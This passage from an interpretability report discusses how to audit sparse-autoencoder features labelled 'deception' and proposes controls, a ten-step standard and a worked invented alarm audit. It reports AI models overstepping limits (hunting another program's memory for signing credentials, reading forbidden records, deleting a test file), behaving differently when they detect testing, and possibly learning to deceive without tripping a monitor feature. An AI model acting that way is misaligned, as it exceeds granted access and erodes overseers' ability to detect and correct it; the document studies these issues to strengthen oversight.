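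The method can also create categories of its own. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial clusters of points. None of the clusters was a subcategory of another, but the SAEs' features made it look as if some were. The regions that described inner clusters covered 92 to 95% of the neighbouring clusters further out, while the regions that described those outer clusters covered only 70 to 73% of the inner ones. A researcher who didn't know how the data were made could easily have taken this for a real hierarchy. Data-driven categories are still a useful source of alternatives that nobody had thought of, but we need to test them like any others.

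### Starting from the decision

On a pragmatic view, the list should come from the decision the label is meant to support. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is correct, and Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide a network also depends on what we want to do with it.

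They imagine three circuits a developer might discover. One hides dangerous abilities when it detects that regulators are testing the model. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. When a user describes chest pain, the third withholds a diagnosis and tells them to get emergency care. All three conceal information, so a test whose only alternative to deception was recipes might label them all "deception". A developer who wants to remove deceptive circuits should delete only the first. To tell it apart from the others, the developer needs a contrast set that includes privacy and medical caution.

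This approach gives us a finite list and a reason for each item on it. We can drop the saffron label because nothing depends on it outside a product such as a cookery website. The label "deception" may then fit a unit in one product but not in another, because the standard changes between products even though the unit responds to any given text the same way.

A more serious problem is that we can work out from the decision which mistakes would be harmful, but not which inputs will cause them. A developer may know that false alarms on honest text are harmful and still not think of the medieval peasant who sincerely gets the facts wrong. Philosophical definitions of lying can suggest some candidates, such as jokes, metaphors and honest errors, but not all of them. Barwich argues that the idea of the grandmother cell, though never clearly disproved, did this kind of damage because it was so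 vague that it hid differences between possible mechanisms. This made it harder to see what Barwich, borrowing a term from the philosophy of science, calls "unconceived alternatives".

The pragmatic view is the best guide to what belongs on the list, but it can't justify relying on a unit for inputs outside the list. We could justify that only if some of what the realist hopes for is true, and the unit follows something stable enough for us to predict its response to new texts. Evidence about how the model computes the unit's activity could support such a prediction better than many more test items of the same kind.

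## What should an audit of a safety-relevant feature show?

A feature audit is a documented check of whether a feature's label is good enough for the decision that depends on it. Researchers have published rules for parts of this audit, and one laboratory has described its use of named features in enough detail to compare with those rules.

### Evidence levels and a checklist

Gupta and colleagues sort claims about misbehaving models by the kind of evidence they need. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does, such as how often it makes misleading statements in a given setting. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has an effect that matters for safety, such as leaving readers with false beliefs. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the model behaves this way, and requires an intervention and tests of other explanations.

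A researcher can find the cause of a behaviour without knowing whether it harms anyone, so these levels of evidence don't form a single ranking. Gupta and colleagues instead match each level to the decisions it can support. Behavioural evidence can be enough to start monitoring a model or to disclose a problem. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting the model, and causal evidence suits a safety argument that must hold in unfamiliar conditions. How much evidence is needed also depends on whether a false alarm or a missed problem would be worse.

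Their checklist for authors has several items that apply directly to features. Authors should list the lookalikes that their definition excludes, write down two to five other explanations for their results, and include harmless examples that share surface cues with the target. They should report how rare the target is. Anyone who claims to have found a cause should check that intervening on it changes the target behaviour more than it changes closely related behaviours.

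That last item is stricter than usual practice. Gupta and colleagues cite the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues as a good example of causal evidence, because removing it stopped refusals and barely changed scores on general ability tests. But Joad and colleagues later found that directions for other things, such as incomplete requests, also cause refusals, which a general ability test would not have revealed.

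An audit should also check its test items. Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of the scenarios in a published deception benchmark lacked the facts needed to judge the replies, although its creators had reported 97.1% agreement with human judges. They also had language models grade one fixed set of replies, and the measured misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the grader and on how they treated borderline scores. Labelling errors of that size could easily hide a feature's real false alarm rate.

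*Case Study*, a web page that applies a similar framework to SAE features, rates them low as a class. It notes that the texts that activate a feature most are circular evidence for its label, because researchers derived the label from those texts. The main open questions it lists are whether a second training run or a different method would find the same feature, and whether another label would fit equally well. The ratings are a judgement rather than a count of studies, and the page says that many features may be real.

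### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. Activity at some points in the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis tested many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the test by chance.

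*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, and that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. They should report a margin of error and test the explanation against a specific alternative, such as a network with random weights. If an analysis finds a convincing "sentiment feature" in a random network, finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

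The paper tests this with probes on BERT and on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers of the trained model.

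A third experiment used place names and a small language model, Pythia 160M. The model's word embeddings, before any layer processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. After the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the last layer's output still accounted for 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than that, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

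A random network still carries information about which words are in the text, and a probe can learn that "dreadful" tends to mean a bad review. The probe may therefore be a good detector, but its accuracy isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about sentiment. The same applies to a deception probe that beats guessing on texts in which liars use different words from honest speakers.

To turn the comparison into a significance test, suppose B random copies yield k scores at least as high as the trained model's. Then

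p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies scores as high as the trained model, p is 1/21, or 0.048. But a deception feature could easily pass this test and still respond to role-play, because a trained model also represents role-play better than a random one does.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats chance findings as an easier problem than incompatible explanations that fit a network equally well. In its smallest example, a network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either holds a 1. Setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Similarly, a model that keeps lying after someone deletes its deception feature may have been using that feature along with something else.

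### What one laboratory tested

In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic used SAE features to study why early versions of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took unauthorized actions. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and publish the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that the model had managed this before, it looked for credentials in the memory of another running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" peaked as the model suggested tools for reading that memory. Anthropic concluded that the model had some awareness that its actions might be unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

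Anthropic then steered the feature in both directions on this transcript. When the feature was turned down, the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the search for credentials, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. If the feature only promoted unsafe code, turning it up should have increased the searching. Anthropic suggests that the feature combines the idea of a forbidden action with a negative reaction to it. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, which fits this reading, but the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

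The obvious similar cases to test are ordinary debugging and authorized security work, which use the same tools. Anthropic's account of the episode doesn't compare it with either, so "code that reads sensitive memory" might describe the feature equally well. Anthropic could have made such comparisons. For its emotion and personality directions, it compared turns before a destructive action with turns before a pause for thought in otherwise similar transcripts.

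In another episode, Anthropic based a conclusion partly on features being inactive. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, but one of its searches was too broad and returned the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign of an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, so the dictionary did contain relevant features. But they may respond to seeing a leaked answer rather than to intending to find one. To use their inactivity as evidence of an accident, we would need to know how often they are active when a model plans such a search on purpose.

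Anthropic interpreted the lack of an active feature differently in a third episode, where the model deleted a test file. A separate tool that describes activations in words indicated that the model was thinking about how it would be graded, but no SAE feature did. Anthropic suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. Both interpretations may be right, but they show why an audit has to measure what a feature misses before anyone draws conclusions from its inactivity.

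Anthropic's work on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, had better controls. Using the tool that describes activations, Anthropic found signs of awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6% of turns in its behavioural tests, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) of real internal use. It also reported that results from a probe for the same concept matched the tool's only weakly. When the researchers suppressed directions for evaluation awareness, misbehaviour rose moderately. As a control, they suppressed directions from neutral sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. This control rules out a general effect of steering, but a direction for "this is fiction" would have been a stricter test of the label.

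By September 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was relying on written descriptions of activations instead of named features. An AI investigator read the descriptions of activations from transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, most of them from an early version of the model. The card doesn't describe the same analysis on unflagged transcripts, so we can't tell how often the investigator would report "awareness of wrongdoing" in ordinary work.

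The question has become more pressing with newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such readings linked evaluation awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. A judge model decides whether the readings are connected to a choice. This is weaker evidence than changing the awareness and measuring the effect on behaviour, and cheema objects that the system card gives little idea of the size or direction of that effect.

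### A proposed standard

The ten steps below are this report's own proposal, based on the evidence in the preceding sections. Not every decision needs all ten.

1. State the claim and the decision it serves. Writing both down first, along with the results that would make you drop the label, prevents a retreat to an easier claim later.
2. Publish the concept vocabulary, the texts, and how you chose them, since every selectivity score depends on them. Include the number of features you searched, because a longer search finds more matches by luck.
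3. Have someone who did not pick the feature choose the near neighbours. The person who picked it has usually already dealt with the alternatives that came to mind. Definitions of lying, logs of past false alarms and clusters of real traffic are all good sources. If experts disagree about whether an item counts as deception, report it separately.
4. Cross the concept with its usual companions. Test role-play with and without deception, and deception with and without role-play, so that you can separate their effects. Jayabahu's advice on training truth probes has the same purpose.
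5. Hold back whole concepts, not just some of the texts for each concept. New texts from the same collection share its quirks, so they are too easy a test.
6. Search for counterexamples. Let people or models who can see the feature's activity try to fool it in both directions, because they may find cases that nobody thought to list. Report what they find separately from the firing rates, and run the same search on a feature with an undisputed label for comparison.
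7. Compare with random and shuffled controls. Shuffle the labels on the texts and repeat the whole search, so that the control includes the luck involved in choosing the best feature. For steering, include directions for near neighbours as well as random ones.
8. Repeat with another dictionary. If the claim is about the model, train a second dictionary from a different seed and run the closest match on the same texts. A fixed alarm doesn't need this step.
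9. Report selectivity as the list grows, with an upper limit on what the untested concepts could do. Start with unrelated topics, then add the near neighbours and the held-back concepts. At each stage, give the response to the best alternative, not just an average.
10. Retest when the model, the dictionary or the traffic changes. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed as Claude Mythos Preview went through later training, so an audit of one version can't vouch for the next.

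### An invented audit

Suppose a company wants an alarm for deceptive replies in a chat service. At the chosen threshold, a feature fires on 92% of deceptive texts and 1% of ordinary ones. One reply in 1,000 is deceptive. If we treat all other replies as ordinary, then by Bayes' rule 8.4% of alarms are genuine.

An outside tester then adds two closely related concepts to the test, honest role-play and sarcasm. The feature fires on 40% of honest role-play, which makes up 3% of the traffic, and on 55% of sarcasm, which makes up 1%. The table shows the expected results for a million replies.

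| Kind of reply | Replies | Share that set off the alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1,000 | 92% | 920 |
| Role-play | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 |
| Sarcasm | 10,000 | 55% | 5,500 |
| Ordinary | 959,000 | 1% | 9,590 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2.8% | 28,010 |

Only 920 of the 28,010 alarms (3.3%) are genuine. Role-play and sarcasm are a small part of the traffic but produce over 60% of the alarms.

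Whether this is acceptable depends on how the alarms are used. A team that reviews flagged replies would read about 30 for each genuine case, which may be tolerable if they only read a sample. An automatic stop would interrupt 12,000 role-playing users to catch 920 deceptive replies. Based on the table, adding a second classifier that removed 90% of the role-play and sarcasm alarms and 5% of the genuine ones would leave about 12,200 alarms, of which 874, or 7.2%, would be genuine. Most of the remaining false alarms would come from ordinary replies, so a better role-play filter would hardly help.

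The company might also want to be reassured when the feature doesn't activate on a reply. Of the roughly 972,000 replies on which it doesn't activate, 80 are deceptive, or about one in 12,000, compared with one in 1,000 among all replies. This calculation assumes the deceptive test texts resemble real deception.

Crossing deception with role-play tests part of this assumption. Suppose half of the deceptive texts came from role-play prompts, and the feature fired on 97% of those and 87% of the rest. By the method used earlier for harm and alarming words, the average effect of deception is

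[(97 − 40) + (87 − 1)] / 2 = 71.5 percentage points

and the average effect of role-play is

[(97 − 87) + (40 − 1)] / 2 = 24.5 percentage points

The feature therefore responds more to deception than to role-play, but role-play noticeably raises its firing rate. If real deception in the service happens outside role-play, the feature misses 13% of it instead of 8%.

#### As the list grows

The tester had collected 600 other concepts that might activate the feature and held back 60 at random. Of those 60, only advice on bluffing at poker activates the feature in more than a fifth of its texts. The rate for that advice is 60%, and it makes up 0.2% of the traffic.

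| Alternatives to deception | Highest firing rate among them | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts | 1% | 8.4% |
| And role-play | 40% | 4.1% |
| And sarcasm | 55% | 3.3% |
| And the 60 held-back concepts | 60% | 3.2% |

The share of genuine alarms has nearly stopped falling, which is reassuring for this service. The best alternative is still rising, so "deception" looks less and less like an exclusive label. By the reasoning used for silent neurons, one failure in 60 gives an upper limit of 7.7%, so as many as 46 of the 600 concepts could set off the feature more than a fifth of the time. This limit does not cover concepts the tester never thought to collect.

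A simple count can reveal some missing concepts. If deceptive and ordinary texts were the only kinds that mattered, 20,000 replies from the live service would produce about 220 alarms. With role-play, sarcasm and poker advice in the traffic, they will produce about 580. From an excess that large, the company can infer that its vocabulary is missing something, and reading a sample of the alarms should show what. The count won't reveal a concept that is rare now but becomes common later, for example if the company starts selling to poker clubs.

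### How to word the result

The label is the part of an audit that most people will see. These wordings, also a proposal, make the claim match the evidence.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Responds to deception" | It fires more on new deceptive texts than on unrelated texts, and the difference is larger than a search with shuffled labels produces. |
| "Prefers deception to role-play and sarcasm" | It responds more to deception than to each alternative in the sentence, in texts that differ in little else. |
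| "Detects deception in this service" | Misses, false alarms and the share of genuine alarms, measured on realistic traffic. |
| "Is selective for deception" | Low firing rates on near neighbours, including held-back ones, a search for counterexamples, and a limit for untested concepts. |
| "Influences deception" | Steering it changes deception more than related behaviours, and more than steering random or neighbouring directions does. |
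| "Represents deception" | It is selective, covers many kinds of deception, recurs in other dictionaries, and the model uses its ordinary activity as a sign of deception. |

Like Gupta and colleagues' evidence levels, the wordings do not form a strict sequence, because a feature can influence deception without being selective for it, and can be a useful alarm without influencing anything. "Represents" comes last because readers tend to assume it implies all the wordings above it in the table.

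The company can say that the invented feature "prefers deception to role-play and sarcasm" if the comparison texts are well matched, and that the feature "detects deception in this service" if it publishes the 3.2% alongside that claim. The feature is not selective. The "unsafe and risky code" feature in Claude Mythos Preview influenced the search for credentials in the transcript that Anthropic tested. This is a more modest claim than saying that the model knew its conduct was unsafe.

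### Objections

#### An audit costs too much

Some of the controls take little computing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several need at most one extra run of the model, and that researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate margins of error. Twenty random controls are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level. The human work takes longer. If the tester wrote 100 texts for each of the 60 held-back concepts and someone spent a minute checking each, the checking would take 100 hours. A second dictionary for a large model could require far more computing.

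The effort of an audit is hard to justify for a feature that only helps researchers decide what to read next. Gupta and colleagues accept that exploratory work needn't meet the same standard as long as researchers call it exploratory. They also consider the objection that waiting for evidence is itself dangerous, as when companies and governments used demands for more proof to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They answer that people can act on weak evidence if they describe it as weak. A developer can switch on an unaudited deception alarm today, but can't yet tell a regulator that the alarm's silence shows the model was honest.

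#### An alarm doesn't need a meaning

People don't ask whether a smoke alarm represents fire, even though it also responds to burnt toast. This is a good argument for judging a feature used as an alarm by its misses and false alarms. A developer who does so could label the unit "feature 4,512" instead of "deception". If the traffic stays the same and the team keeps checking fresh samples, steps 4 and 8 add little.

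The measured rates describe the old traffic, so when the traffic changes, people use the feature's label to guess the new rates, and the label can mislead them. Someone who believes that feature 4,512 detects deception will expect it to work in a service for novelists, while someone who knows about the 40% on role-play will not. Similarly, people can use smoke alarms effectively because they know that toasters set them off and install the alarms elsewhere.

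#### A published list can be trained against

A developer could tune a probe until it passes every item on a published list. Some of this tuning would improve the probe, as it did for von Klinski and colleagues' retrained lie probe. But once developers train on a list, it no longer indicates how the probe will do on other concepts, so the audit holds some concepts back. The tester can publish how the held-back concepts were drawn and a digital fingerprint of the texts, so that others can later confirm that nobody swapped them. The held-back set also becomes less informative with each new probe tried on it, because the best of many attempts will pass partly by luck. An outside body could hold the set and replace items as it publishes them.

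Training the model against the feature is more dangerous. If training penalizes a model whenever its deception feature is active, the model can become honest, or it can learn to deceive without activating the feature. In either case, the feature would still pass an audit on the old texts if the change affected only the model's own lies. Anthropic reports that it never used feature activity directly as a training signal for Claude Mythos Preview, but sometimes fixed training problems it had found using features. Fixing a faulty task is much safer than penalizing a feature, though it still gives the features some influence over what the model learns. An audit should therefore report whether anyone used the feature in training, and include new examples of deception that the model produced after that training ended.
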